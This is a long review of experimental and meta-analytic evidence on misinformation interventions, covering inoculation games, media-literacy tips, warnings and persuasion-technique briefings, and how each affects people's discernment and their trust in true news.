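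An earlier review, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu and colleagues, 2023), did look at true information. It combined 42 studies with 42,530 participants and concluded that inoculation improves discernment. Only 12 of the studies, from five articles, reported how well people distinguished credible from misleading information. Seabrooke and colleagues also note that the review mixed games with other kinds of inoculation. They looked separately at the studies that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham had also reanalyzed, and found that Lu and colleagues' own figures for these mostly showed real news losing credibility. The two reviews therefore disagree much less about these studies than their conclusions suggest.

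The strongest evidence for inoculation comes from Simchon and colleagues, whose 33 experiments had 37,025 participants. They used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates an average effect while allowing results to vary between experiments. Both games and videos consistently improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable news, and neither made people generally more skeptical. Simchon and colleagues conclude that inoculation is safe to use on a large scale.

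A preprint with a similar number of participants reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* is a network meta-analysis, which compares several treatments at once, including some that no experiment has tested side by side. It uses individual data from 30 experiments with 30,530 participants. Inoculation and media literacy made people stricter without improving their discernment. Paying people for correct answers raised d′ by about 0.20 and did not change their threshold.

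| Analysis | What it pooled | Effect on discernment | Effect on general suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modirrousta-Galian and Higham | Five studies of two games | No gain where items were comparable | More suspicion |
| Simchon and colleagues | 33 experiments on games and videos | Better | No increase |
| *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions* | 30 experiments on many kinds of training | No reliable gain from inoculation | More suspicion |

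The preprint *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* offers weaker evidence on inoculation than its headline number of participants suggests. Its supporting tables show that only 729 of the 19,260 people in the main analysis had received inoculation. For them, the estimated change in d′ was 0.002, with a plausible range from −0.127 to 0.144, so the result is compatible with either a modest gain or a modest loss. For media literacy, which 5,015 people had received, the estimate was 0.078, and the range only just included zero.

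Inoculation increased strictness by an estimated 0.104 (range 0.008 to 0.212). In the preprint, a higher criterion means more suspicion, so c as defined here would fall by the same amount. For someone who rejects 60 percent of manipulative messages and 20 percent of honest ones, this shift would raise the two rates to about 64 and 23 percent. If 50 of every 1,000 messages were manipulative, the person would catch two more of them and wrongly reject about 29 more honest ones. The shift in outlook is small, but it would do more harm than good if missing a manipulative message and rejecting an honest one were equally harmful.

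### Why the analyses disagree

Part of the conflict over discernment may come from treating an effect too small to detect as no effect. The 14 listed *Bad News* experiments give 15 estimates of how players' discernment changed, because some experiments had more than one group or set of headlines. Fourteen of the estimates are above zero, although some of those players had also done feedback exercises after the game. Most are below 0.2 standard deviations, and only six are statistically reliable. An experiment with 200 people will usually miss an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, but an analysis of 37,025 people could detect it. The gain Simchon and colleagues found and the repeated "no improvement" results could therefore both be consistent with a small benefit. Some of that apparent benefit may not be real, because many of these experiments lacked control groups and the ratings for true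 news in the 2019 experiment were nearly perfect.

The early experiments usually found a larger shift toward suspicion than gain in discernment, so sample size does not explain the conflict over suspicion. Control groups explain some of it. In the 2020 experiment, suspicion rose by 0.47 standard deviations among people who had played *Bad News* and by 0.12 in the control group. In the 2021 experiment in the table, it rose by 0.87 and 0.20. Subtracting the control group's change leaves most of the shift in both experiments.

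Modirrousta-Galian and Higham looked only at games, while Simchon and colleagues also included videos, which might do less to encourage distrust because viewers never practice deceiving anyone. But videos can't fully explain the different results, because Simchon and colleagues report better discernment without added suspicion for games as well. Their larger collection of game experiments probably used different headlines, or a different balance of true and false ones, from the early studies.

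Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, also cautions that all 33 experiments come from one extended research group, so any flaw in their shared materials would affect the pooled result. For example, if the false items all had clear but unrealistic signs of falsehood, training could help people spot those items without helping them much with real misinformation. In that case, the 33 similar studies should not count 33 times as much as one contrary result from elsewhere. Stafford knows of no such flaw and praises the group for sharing its data and code and registering its plans in advance. The new analysis made Stafford more inclined to think that inoculation works, but not certain.

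This concern applies to both sides, because the 2023 reanalysis also relied on data from proponents of inoculation. Shared materials can't by themselves explain why two analyses of one group's work disagree. They matter more for whether either result would hold for other news. In the Indian experiment, for instance, each set of six false headlines had two examples of impersonation, two of conspiracy theories and two of discrediting opponents. The game teaches all three techniques, so a player could do well by recognising them. The experiment on viral falsehoods partly addresses the worry about realism, because its false posts had circulated on social media, but it found hardly any gain in discernment.

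Evidence from outside the group is limited. The study of Canadian students found no gain, but it had only 353 participants. Seabrooke and colleagues tested another 150 people, and two of the three researchers had already published criticism of the game. A larger study, *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, used neither a game nor a video. Its accuracy-focused inoculation made people slightly better at judging false statements that argued for delaying climate action (d of about 0.11) and left their judgements of true statements about the same. This was an exploratory analysis of one topic, but it suggests that inoculation can reduce belief in false statements without a matching loss of trust in true ones.

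Analyses also differ in how they turn ratings into "true" and "false" answers. An ROC analysis can use every point on a seven-point scale as a possible cutoff. To calculate d′, researchers usually have to divide the scale in two and decide what to do with the middle rating of 4. The network meta-analysis counted middle ratings as missing and excluded participants with missing values, losing about 28 percent of its participants overall.

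That choice removes people who were unsure, and training might affect them most. It can also distort results in either direction. If a player rates a true post 5 before the game and 4 afterwards, the second rating does not count, so the loss of trust disappears from the data. If another player rates a false post 4 before the game and 3 afterwards, only the later, correct rejection remains, so the improvement disappears. Without knowing how often each happened, nobody can tell which way the rule shifted the result.

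The wording of the question seems to matter less. Studies by the game's developers usually ask how reliable a post is. The Canadian teams asked how true or accurate it was and still reproduced the fall in belief in false tweets. Graham and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people gave similar ratings whether the question used "accurate", "reliable" or "trustworthy". Posts chosen to display a manipulation technique may still differ from ordinary false news, whichever question researchers ask.

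These experiments suggest that training probably improves discernment slightly when the false items use the techniques it covered. It is unclear whether players also become more suspicious of accurate news, but the early game experiments give good reason to check. A planned meta-analysis, *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?*, could settle part of the argument. It will reanalyze individual ratings from studies found through a systematic literature review, so it would not depend on one group's materials. However, it will also treat middle ratings as missing, so it will not solve the problem with those ratings.

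The balance of true and false items may matter more than any statistical choice. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* discusses some evidence from Maertens and colleagues that playing *Bad News* raised ratings of true items when a test contained equal numbers of true and false ones, but not when most were false. Three quarters of the items in the Canadian and Indian tests were false, as were six in seven in the 2020 experiment. Participants may have noticed that most items were false and become more suspicious as a result, which would have been sensible during the test. Ordinary news feeds contain mostly true news, so experiments with a similar mix would give a better idea of how much distrust players take away from the game.

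## Media-literacy tips and general warnings

In April 2017, Facebook put tips for spotting false news at the top of users' feeds in 14 countries and printed them in full-page newspaper advertisements. *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news* (Guess, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) describes the tips as almost surely the most widely distributed lesson of their kind. News coverage has spread a vaguer version of the same message. Major US newspapers published 1,979 articles mentioning "fake news", "misinformation" or "disinformation" in 2010 and 9,012 in 2017, according to *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024).

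Unlike an inoculation video, a news story about the spread of misinformation doesn't teach people to recognize any manipulation technique. A tip list gives general rules, such as being skeptical of headlines, but it covers many signs briefly without explaining any in detail. Both the news story and the tip list also give readers the impression that false news is common enough to need a warning.

Believing that false news is more common can by itself change how people judge news. Under signal detection theory, if 5 percent of items are false and rejecting a true item is as bad as accepting a false one, a person should reject an item only when the evidence is more than 19 times as likely if the item is false as if it is true. If a warning persuades someone that 20 percent of items are false, that threshold drops to four. That person will then reject more false items and more true ones without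 being any better at telling them apart. This would help someone who had underestimated the amount of false news, but a warning can also make people overestimate it.

*A digital media literacy intervention for older adults improves resilience* describes the same risk using truth-default theory, which holds that people believe what others tell them unless something makes them suspicious. In earlier lie-detection experiments, making participants suspicious of a sender made them better at judging false messages but worse at judging true ones.

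### General warnings

Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2020), in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, tested a warning modeled on Facebook's message, which told people about misleading articles and gave advice on identifying them. The 2,994 participants, all in the United States, rated six false and three true political headlines on a scale from 1 (not at all accurate) to 4 (very accurate).

The warning lowered ratings of false headlines by 0.08 points and ratings of true headlines by 0.12. The difference was not statistically reliable, so the warning may have reduced belief in both equally. Tags on particular false headlines lowered their ratings more, by 0.24 points for "Disputed" and 0.34 for "Rated false", and neither tag reduced belief in the true headlines.

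The tags may even have limited the harm from the general warning. Among people who also saw "Rated false" tags, the warning left ratings of true headlines almost unchanged. Clayton and colleagues had not predicted this, and the result could be due to chance. But a tag shows people which item to doubt, which might make them less inclined to doubt the rest.

Van der Meer, Hameleers and Ohme (2023), in *Can Fighting Misinformation Have a Negative Spillover Effect?*, measured only trust in true news. They randomly gave 1,305 Americans something to read about either climate change or elite control of the media, then asked them to rate the credibility of four true headlines from 0 to 100. One group read a false article, and another read the same article followed by a fact-check. A third read a warning that misinformation was spreading fast. A fourth read a literacy message explaining that misinformation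 can do harm but relatively few people encounter it. The control group read about the restoration of a painting.

People who had read the warning or the false article found the true headlines less credible than the control group did. The fact-check group did not differ reliably from the control group. Participants rated no false headlines, so the experiment cannot show whether the warning also helped people reject falsehoods. Studies that use only false items cannot show whether a warning reduces trust in true information.

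People who read the literacy message trusted the headlines more than those who read the warning, but no more than the control group. Van der Meer and colleagues suggest that such messages can help where warnings are common. That is plausible, but no participant read both texts, so the results don't show that reassurance can undo the effect of a warning.

### Facebook's tips in the United States and India

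Guess and colleagues tested the tips on much larger samples. Just after the 2018 midterm elections, they surveyed 4,907 Americans, some of whom read Facebook's ten tips word for word. In India, they surveyed 3,273 people online and 3,744 in person in a largely rural part of Uttar Pradesh, using six tips adapted from Facebook and WhatsApp. All the headlines in the studies had circulated recently.

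On the four-point scale, the tips lowered Americans' ratings of false headlines by 0.196 and of mainstream headlines by 0.046. In the Indian online survey, they lowered ratings by 0.126 and 0.071, respectively. The table shows the share of headlines that people rated as somewhat or very accurate, and the d′ and c calculated from those shares, where a lower c means more suspicion.

| Group | False headlines believed | Mainstream headlines believed | d′ | c |
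|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, no tips | 32% | 57% | 0.64 | −0.15 |
| United States, tips | 24% | 55% | 0.83 | −0.29 |
| India online, no tips | 49% | 63% | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| India online, tips | 44% | 60% | 0.40 | 0.05 |

The American group became more discerning and more suspicious. The Indian group mostly became more suspicious. Its gain in d′ is so small that rounding in the percentages could account for nearly all of it. Guess and colleagues report that discernment improved by 26.5 percent in the United States and about 17 percent in India, but they calculated these gains from difference scores, which can mislead.

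Other results also suggest that the two groups used the tips differently. Americans lowered their ratings most for headlines that people without the tips already found implausible. The Indian participants did not, and seem to have become more skeptical of headlines in general. They may have found the tips harder to understand, since only 28 percent answered all the questions about them correctly, compared with 66 percent in the United States. In the face-to-face survey, where only 11 percent of people used WhatsApp, the tips had no reliable effect on belief in either kind of headline.

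Facebook's campaign inspired both these tips and the warning that Clayton and colleagues tested, but only the tips clearly reduced belief in false headlines more than in true ones. This may be because the American participants who read the tips could see each headline's web domain, whereas Clayton and colleagues left out the source. People can do little with advice on judging sources when they can't see the source, and the advice may only make them more suspicious. The studies also used different headlines and participants, so this explanation is a guess.

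Tips may work less well outside political news. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* reports that American adults became more skeptical of both accurate and inaccurate news about cancer. *Effects of a News Literacy Video on News Literacy Perceptions* reports that after watching a clip about news literacy, people rated the next video as less credible whether it contained misinformation or good information. They also valued news literacy more but did not think their own had improved.

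It is hard to tell which media-literacy tips help and which only make people suspicious. Guess, McGregor and colleagues point out in *Unbundling Digital Media Literacy Tips* that researchers have generally tested tips in bundles. If a list contained one useful rule about checking sources and several that merely encourage doubt, an experiment on the whole list would measure only their combined effect.

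### An attempt to design out the suspicion

Hoes and colleagues tried to reduce the side effects by rewriting the messages. They ran three online experiments with 6,127 people: 2,008 in the United States, 2,147 in Poland and 1,972 in Hong Kong. Each participant saw two posts on a mock Facebook page. Everyone outside the control group also saw either a standard or a redesigned version of one of three interventions.

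- The standard fact-check emphasized the politician or outlet behind a false claim. The redesigned one emphasized the claim itself, to avoid spreading distrust of politicians and the media.
- The standard tips explained how to spot fake news. The redesigned tips explained how to spot partisan bias and recognize balanced reporting.
- The standard news story covered misinformation without saying how common it was. The redesigned story added that it was not widespread.

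Participants then used a four-point scale to rate the accuracy of three true statements and two false ones that the researchers had made up. The table gives the change in perceived accuracy compared with the control group. A dash means no statistically reliable change.

| Message | False, US | True, US | False, Poland | True, Poland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fact-check | −0.35 | −0.11 | −0.21 | – |
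| Redesigned fact-check | −0.37 | – | −0.29 | −0.16 |
| Standard tips | −0.14 | – | – | – |
| Redesigned tips | – | −0.10 | – | −0.16 |
| Standard news story | −0.14 | −0.13 | – | −0.13 |
| Redesigned news story | −0.27 | −0.13 | – | −0.14 |

In Hong Kong, no message had a reliable effect on belief in true or false statements, although the estimates were mostly in the same direction. Hoes and colleagues suggest that this might be because the sample was younger. Only 9 percent of participants there were 55 or older, compared with about a third in the other two countries, and younger people may already have had more practice with online corrections.

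According to the abstract, all the interventions reduced belief in false information but also damaged the credibility of factual information. In the detailed results, however, the standard tips, which resemble Facebook's, did not reliably reduce belief in true statements in any of the three countries. The news stories did reliably reduce it in both the United States and Poland, which fits the idea that hearing about misinformation can cause doubt even when people don't learn how to detect it.

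The redesign did not solve the problem. The new fact-check reliably reduced belief in true statements in Poland but not in the United States, while the old fact-check did the reverse. The new tips did worst, because they reduced belief in true statements in both countries without reliably reducing belief in false ones. Perhaps people who learn to look for bias find it in accurate statements too. Telling readers that misinformation was not widespread didn't protect their trust in true statements either.

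Direct comparisons between the old and new versions almost never showed a reliable difference. The rewording was subtle, and more than a third of participants failed a question checking whether they had taken in the message. The results were the same among those who passed, however. A separate Bayesian analysis gave moderate evidence that the versions differed, so the experiments don't rule out a benefit from redesign. Hoes and colleagues propose that future messages give a figure for how rare misinformation is, but van der Meer and colleagues cite earlier research in which such figures made people think misinformation was more widespread and influential.

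Hoes and colleagues, too, measured discernment by subtracting average ratings. It improved only among Americans who saw a fact-check. In Poland, the standard news story made it worse. The evidence was too weak to show whether the other messages changed it.

### The case for media literacy

The most favorable evidence comes from *Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation* (Huang, Jia and Yu, 2024), which combined 49 experiments with a total of 81,155 participants. It found that belief in misinformation fell by 0.27 standard deviations, sharing of it fell by 1.04, and discernment rose by 0.76.

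Greater suspicion alone could explain the falls in belief and sharing, so the result for discernment is better evidence. But the meta-analysis's abstract gives no separate result for belief in true news, so it is unclear whether the lessons raised or lowered it. Any experiments that relied on difference scores could also have distorted the size of the gain in discernment.

The effect of 0.76 is also surprisingly large. When Guess and colleagues compared their American result with other randomized media-literacy experiments, theirs was the largest reduction in belief in false headlines, at only 0.20 standard deviations. The network meta-analysis that found little or no gain in d′ from media literacy also makes 0.76 look high for a short list of tips. Longer teaching probably explains some of the difference, because Huang and colleagues found stronger effects when lessons ran over several sessions.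 They also found stronger effects among college students than among adults from online crowdsourcing platforms. Their meta-analysis is therefore a good reason to expect benefits from a course, but it is much weaker evidence about the effect of a post that someone scrolls past.

### The size of the losses and how long they last

In the American test of Facebook's tips, belief in mainstream headlines fell less than a quarter as much as belief in false ones. In the Indian online survey, it fell just over half as much. For the standard news story in the United States, the two falls were nearly equal. For the general warning that Clayton and colleagues tested, the estimated fall in belief was larger for true headlines than for false ones.

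Tips that reduce belief in false news more than belief in true news can still lead people to make more mistakes overall, because people see much more true news. If 50 of every 1,000 headlines were false, the changes in the American survey would mean that people believed four fewer false headlines and 19 fewer true ones. However, Guess and colleagues used records of the news sites that some participants visited to estimate that the tips would raise the share of encountered stories that people judged correctly from 62.9 to 64.6 percent.

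Of that 1.7-point gain, 1.2 points come from believing fewer dubious stories, so the rest must come from believing more true ones. This is possible because Americans get most of their news from prominent outlets, and the tips may have slightly raised belief in those outlets' headlines, though the evidence for that is weak. If the tips instead lowered belief in those headlines by two percentage points, as they did for mainstream headlines overall, the benefit would disappear. Whether the tips help therefore depends on which true stories people start to doubt, because a small loss of trust matters more for outlets people read every day than for an unfamiliar website.

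Most of the measured effects fade quickly. When Hoes and colleagues surveyed their American participants again a week later, belief in false and true statements was no longer reduced. The effects of the tips in the American survey lasted longer. About three weeks later, people who had read them still rated false headlines 0.08 points lower than the control group did, less than half the original effect. The drop in belief in mainstream headlines was no longer statistically reliable, although the share that people believed was still about two percentage points lower. In India, neither effect was detectable in the second survey.

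A Hungarian experiment, *Softly empowering a prosocial expert in the family*, had a more encouraging result. After four weeks, the intervention group believed fake political news less than the control group did (d = 0.27), and the two groups believed real political news equally. The gain in discernment between real and fake news was statistically significant (p = 0.014), but the Bayesian analysis favored no gain by about four to one.

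Because the benefits fade, Guess and colleagues recommend repeating the lessons regularly. Repetition could also renew the doubt about true news. In the experiments by Hoes and colleagues, a single exposure had little effect on people's general trust in journalists, scientists and other institutions, but people who follow the news may read about misinformation every week. Neither team tested whether the small losses build up with repeated warnings.

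## Why learned warning signs also catch honest messages

Most resistance training teaches people to look for warning signs, such as frightening language, urgency or an appeal to authority. A sign helps only if it is more common in false messages than in true ones. If it is equally common in both, people who learn to distrust it will reject more honest messages without getting better at telling true from false.

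### How much a sign tells a reader

The likelihood ratio, used earlier to find the best threshold, also shows how informative a single sign is:

likelihood ratio = share of false messages with the sign / share of true messages with the sign

Once a reader notices the sign, the odds that the message is false are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them, which means the sign is evidence that the message is true.

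Suppose emotional language appears in 65 percent of false messages and 50 percent of true ones, making it 1.3 times as common in false messages. If 5 percent of messages are false, the odds that a given message is false start at 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Noticing emotional language multiplies those odds by 1.3, to about 0.068, which raises the probability that the message is false from 5 percent to about 6.4 percent.

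In the table, the sign appears in 65 percent of false messages, and only its frequency in true messages varies. The last column shows what would happen if someone rejected every message with the sign.

| True messages with the sign | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a message with the sign is false | True messages rejected for each false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.72 | 3.7% | 26 |
| 65% | 1 | 5% | 19 |
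| 50% | 1.3 | 6.4% | 15 |
| 10% | 6.5 | 25% | 3 |
| 1% | 65 | 77% | 0.3 |

To know how well a sign identifies false messages, we therefore also have to count how often it appears in true ones. Its usefulness also depends on the kind of message. Nearly every real flood warning is urgent and frightening, so urgency could easily have a ratio below 1 among emergency alerts. The FBI's email to Karen was unexpected and alarming, but so is almost any true warning about fraud. A demand to pay a fine in gift cards is much more informative, because real authorities hardly ever make one.

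The earlier threshold of 19 assumes a 5 percent base rate and equally harmful mistakes. To pass it, a sign found in 65 percent of false messages would have to appear in fewer than 3.4 percent of true ones. Weaker signs can add up, since the ratios of independent signs multiply, but passing 19 would take twelve independent signs with a ratio of 1.3 each. Real signs are rarely independent. A message about a danger is likely to be both frightening and urgent whether or not the danger exists, so a reader who has noticed that the message is frightening learns little more from its urgency.

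### Counting signs in fact-checked claims

The 65 percent figure comes from *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026), the largest attempt so far to count these signs. It covers 214,646 claims, in 51 languages, that 236 organizations fact-checked between January 2019 and April 2024. The language model GPT-4o listed up to five persuasion tactics in each claim. Two researchers then sorted the resulting 28,000 labels into 48 strategies and placed most of these in 13 groups.

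Appeals to authority and emotional appeals each appeared in about 65 percent of claims, appeals to fear in 30 percent and conspiracy theories in 5.5 percent. Fear, conspiracy and made-up information appeared together more often than expected by chance, and this held in each of the 15 languages with the most claims. More than 99.9 percent of the claims used at least one strategy from the list, so noticing that a claim uses one can't help anyone decide whether to believe it.

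A collection like this can supply only the numerator of the likelihood ratio. Fact-checkers had rated 76.3 percent of the claims false, 4.3 percent true, and the rest somewhere in between, and the 65 percent figures cover all of them. Counting the signs separately in the roughly 9,200 true claims wouldn't solve the problem. Fact-checkers choose claims that seem worth checking, so the true ones they publish probably look more dubious than ordinary true news.

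Some of the labels also depend on knowing whether a claim is true. The authority group includes "false attribution", which means citing a reputable source to support false or misleading information. GPT-4o found it in 23.7 percent of claims. A reader who doesn't yet know whether a claim is false can see only that it cites a reputable source, as much accurate news does.

There is some evidence that emotional language has a ratio above 1, at least on social media. Phillips, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional language reduces belief in false claims*, cite several studies that found it more often in deceptive posts. But among fact-checked claims, Guo and colleagues found emotional appeals in 80 percent of the Arabic ones and 39 percent of the Polish ones, so a ratio measured in one language may not hold in another.

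### Teaching the signs with a reminder

Guo and colleagues knew that a list of signs might make people suspicious of all persuasive writing. They therefore wrote a short reminder that a persuasion strategy shows "how a claim is communicated, not whether it is true", and tested it separately from the list. They compared five conditions:

- no briefing
- an accuracy prompt, which asked whether the claim was accurate to the best of the reader's knowledge
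- the reminder alone
- the list of strategies, with how common each one is and which tend to appear together
- the full briefing, which combined the list and the reminder

The researchers first tested language models, which companies also use to screen content. Two lightweight models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated how believable claims were on a scale from 1 to 7 while role-playing 50 simulated American adults. GPT-4o had written the 240 false claims, and the 40 true ones came from news outlets and official sources. The table covers the true claims and the roughly 100 false ones on which each model reported having no relevant factual knowledge. A larger ROC area means better discernment.

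| Briefing | GPT-4o-mini: true | GPT-4o-mini: false | GPT-4o-mini: ROC area | Gemini: true | Gemini: false | Gemini: ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.03 | 3.75 | 0.60 | 5.26 | 4.38 | 0.68 |
| Accuracy prompt | 3.89 | 3.65 | 0.59 | 5.11 | 3.95 | 0.70 |
| Reminder alone | 4.19 | 3.78 | 0.63 | 5.45 | 4.17 | 0.74 |
| Strategies alone | 4.20 | 2.90 | 0.77 | 4.82 | 4.38 | 0.60 |
| Full briefing | 4.69 | 3.03 | 0.78 | 5.40 | 3.44 | 0.81 |

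When Gemini received the list of strategies without the reminder, its ratings of true claims fell by 0.44 points and its ratings of false claims didn't change, so it was worse at telling true from false than with no briefing. Adding the reminder reversed this decline and produced Gemini's best result.

GPT-4o-mini showed no such loss. The list alone improved its discernment about as much as the full briefing, and the reminder mainly made it more trusting, raising its ratings of true claims by 0.49 points and of false ones by 0.13. The same list can help one model and harm another, so anyone who gives a screening model a list of warning signs should check how the list affects its judgement of true claims.

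### The trial with people

In July 2026, Guo and colleagues ran a preregistered trial that randomly assigned 749 American adults to the same five conditions. People who received the list of strategies also practiced on three claims and got feedback. Everyone then rated 20 claims, 13 of them false.

| Briefing | Belief in true claims | Belief in false claims | ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.08 | 3.03 | 0.76 |
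| Accuracy prompt | 5.09 | 2.92 | 0.78 |
| Reminder alone | 5.08 | 3.12 | 0.76 |
| Strategies alone | 5.09 | 2.94 | 0.79 |
| Full briefing | 5.08 | 2.80 | 0.80 |

The full briefing widened the gap between true and false claims by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.19 before correction for multiple tests). The gain in ROC area just reached significance (p = 0.047), but only after excluding three people who had entered through a leaked link. With them included, p was 0.20.

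The briefing seemed to help when people didn't know the topic. On claims they rated as unfamiliar, the gap widened by 0.42 points (95% interval 0.03 to 0.80), compared with 0.04 on familiar ones. In a planned test, Guo and colleagues found that the effect clearly depended on familiarity (p = 0.0004). One plausible reason is that people who can't check a claim against what they know rely more on how it is written. However, participants rated their familiarity after the briefing, so the briefing could have influenced those ratings. About 15 percent of people who received the list dropped out, compared with 8 percent of the others, so those who stayed in the list group may have been more motivated.

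Average belief in true claims was almost identical in all five groups, including people who received the list without the reminder, and the trial was large enough to rule out all but a small fall. The harm seen in Gemini therefore did not appear in people. The trial also does not show that people need the reminder, because the full briefing's results did not differ reliably from those of the list alone.

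These results are encouraging, but the choice of claims made it easy to protect trust in the true ones. The true claims were plain statements of fact, such as the dates and theme of the 2024 World Economic Forum meeting. Four fifths of the 240 false claims came from prompts that gave GPT-4o a list of persuasion strategies to draw on. The warning signs were probably much more common in the false claims, so their likelihood ratio would be far higher than in ordinary news. A harder test would include true claims that frighten people or quote experts, which a trained reader might wrongly reject.

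People who write false claims can also adapt. In another experiment with simulated readers, Guo and colleagues found that giving GPT-4o the playbook made its falsehoods more believable, raising their average rating from 2.68 to as much as 2.94. The full briefing more than cancelled this gain, but those falsehoods used the strategies it described. A propagandist who knew which signs people had learned to look for could leave them out, and the signs' likelihood ratios would fall.

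### Spotting emotion without spotting falsehood

Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test of this kind for emotional language in *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*, which covers five studies with 7,286 online participants. They based their headlines on real news items, both true and false, and varied whether each headline was emotionally manipulative. Some participants watched an inoculation video about emotional manipulation.

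The video helped people identify emotional manipulation but did not improve their ability to tell true headlines from false ones. When Pennycook and colleagues combined it with an accuracy prompt, people got better at telling them apart because they believed more of the true headlines.

The likelihood ratio helps explain why the video alone did not work. Phillips and colleagues describe an experiment by Pennycook's team that used 32 headlines, half of them true, each with a more emotional and a less emotional version. Every participant saw the more emotional version of eight true headlines and eight false ones. Emotional language was therefore equally common in true and false headlines, so its likelihood ratio was exactly 1. Even someone who spotted it perfectly could not have used it to tell which headlines were true.

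That makes the experiment a strict test, perhaps stricter than daily life if emotional language really is more common in false posts. It does show that learning to recognize a technique is different from learning to recognize falsehood. The accuracy prompt may have helped the same way as the reminder in Guo and colleagues' briefing, by turning people's attention back to whether the claim was true. This is a guess, and an accuracy prompt alone made no detectable difference in Guo and colleagues' trial.

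Untrained people already discount emotional language. In two experiments with about 1,000 people each, Phillips and colleagues wrote a calm and an emotional version of the same false claim, and people who hadn't seen a fact-check believed the emotional version less. When the researchers reanalyzed responses to the 32 headlines from untrained people only, emotional wording reduced belief in false headlines more than in true ones. Teaching people to distrust emotion may therefore repeat what they already do, and could lead them to overdo it.

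Emotional language may count against honest writers too. On the social media platform X, users can add notes with corrections or missing context to other people's posts, and other users rate how helpful the notes are. Phillips and colleagues found that notes with more emotional language were less likely to be rated helpful. The emotional notes may also have been worse in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the wording lowered their ratings.

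Experiments in a simulated feed also cast doubt on how well the lesson transfers. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, inoculation against emotional manipulation reduced engagement with manipulative posts only when the feed consisted entirely of manipulative posts written by researchers. It had no such effect with real tweets. If people don't apply the lesson in a realistic feed, it will protect them less there but should also cause fewer false alarms.

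### True claims in persuasive wording

An experiment on climate change shows what persuasive wording can do to a true message even without any training. Nohlen (2026), in *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation*, reports on 5,121 people in Germany, France, Ireland, Italy and Poland who read true and false statements about the climate. Some statements used one of seven techniques:

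- appeal to authority
- black-and-white reasoning, which allows only two options
- sowing doubt
- name-calling
- a thought-terminating cliché, a stock phrase that shuts down discussion
- bandwagon, an appeal to what many people believe
- loaded language

*Some persuasion techniques make misinformation more persuasive but backfire for true information*, a summary from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that persuasion techniques slightly reduced agreement overall, mainly because people agreed less with the true statements. The techniques had no significant average effect on agreement with the false ones.

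Name-calling and thought-terminating clichés reduced agreement with both true and false statements. Appeals to authority and black-and-white reasoning increased agreement with false statements but not with true ones. The appeals to authority began with "Renowned climate scientists are confident in their assessment that". This wording did not increase agreement with true statements, even though the agreement of real climate scientists is good evidence on a question few people can investigate for themselves.

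True statements may have lost more support partly because participants agreed with them much more to begin with. About 92 percent agreed that climate change was happening. The Joint Research Centre also notes that the experiment used standard, rather blunt versions of each technique. A more natural mention of scientific opinion might have done better.

These results differ from those of Phillips and colleagues, who found that emotional wording reduced trust in false headlines more than in true ones. The studies covered different topics, countries and techniques, so both findings may be right. Together they suggest that a warning sign's effect on trust has to be measured for each kind of message. The Joint Research Centre recommends that prebunking campaigns teach people to recognize persuasion techniques and that public institutions use these techniques cautiously. Neither Nohlen nor the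 Joint Research Centre reports testing whether such lessons would make people doubt true statements even more.

### Whether misleading content has reliable marks

The philosopher Dan Williams argues that the search for such signs rests on a mistake. He reviewed *Foolproof* for Boston Review, a book in which Sander van der Linden, one of the developers of *Bad News*, describes six techniques as the "DNA" of misinformation. Williams replies that whether a claim is true depends on the world, not on anything in the claim itself. For example, nobody can find out whether fraud decided an election by studying the sentence that says it did.

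Williams then gives examples of honest messages that use four of the six techniques. Reliable news outlets discredit fringe sources. Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech is intensely emotional. Feminist and anti-racist movements have polarized people by van der Linden's definition, which is moving them away from the political center. Some conspiracies are real, such as the one among senior Catholic clergy to cover up child abuse. Selective use of evidence, which is not on the list, is effective because each fact is true and readers can't see what the writer left out.

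The examples show that none of these signs proves a message false, but a sign can still be useful evidence if it is more common in false messages than in true ones. That may well be the case for some of these signs. Williams's stronger objection is that researchers often write test headlines to display the techniques, so a good score may not carry over to real news.

The two techniques that Williams leaves out, impersonation and trolling, may be better warning signs, since honest people seldom pretend to be someone else. But impersonation is hard to detect from the message alone. A good imitation of an FBI email can look the same as a real one, and only checking with the FBI will show whether it is genuine.

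Inoculation researchers have defended their approach in several ways that bear on this objection. They say that they target manipulation, not falsehood. Roozenbeek and colleagues explain that they chose test posts mainly for using a particular technique, and that some may contain "a kernel of truth". Researchers also argue that the techniques are bad ways to argue for any conclusion. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, the paper on the five inoculation videos, says that the research literature consistently identifies these techniques as "epistemologically dubious", meaning that they are poor grounds for belief. According to Williams, van der Linden also defends using invented headlines, because people may already know whether a real story is true.

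Newer experiments separate the two targets more carefully. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* describes ten news stories, each in a manipulative and a neutral version with the same message, so people can't guess from the topic which is manipulative. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation* tests a game called *Bad Vaxx* with 16 headlines that vary separately in whether they are true and whether they are manipulative. Players recognized the right technique 53 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent in the control group. The pooled analysis that Stafford discusses also supports the researchers, since it measured how well people distinguished reliable from unreliable news.

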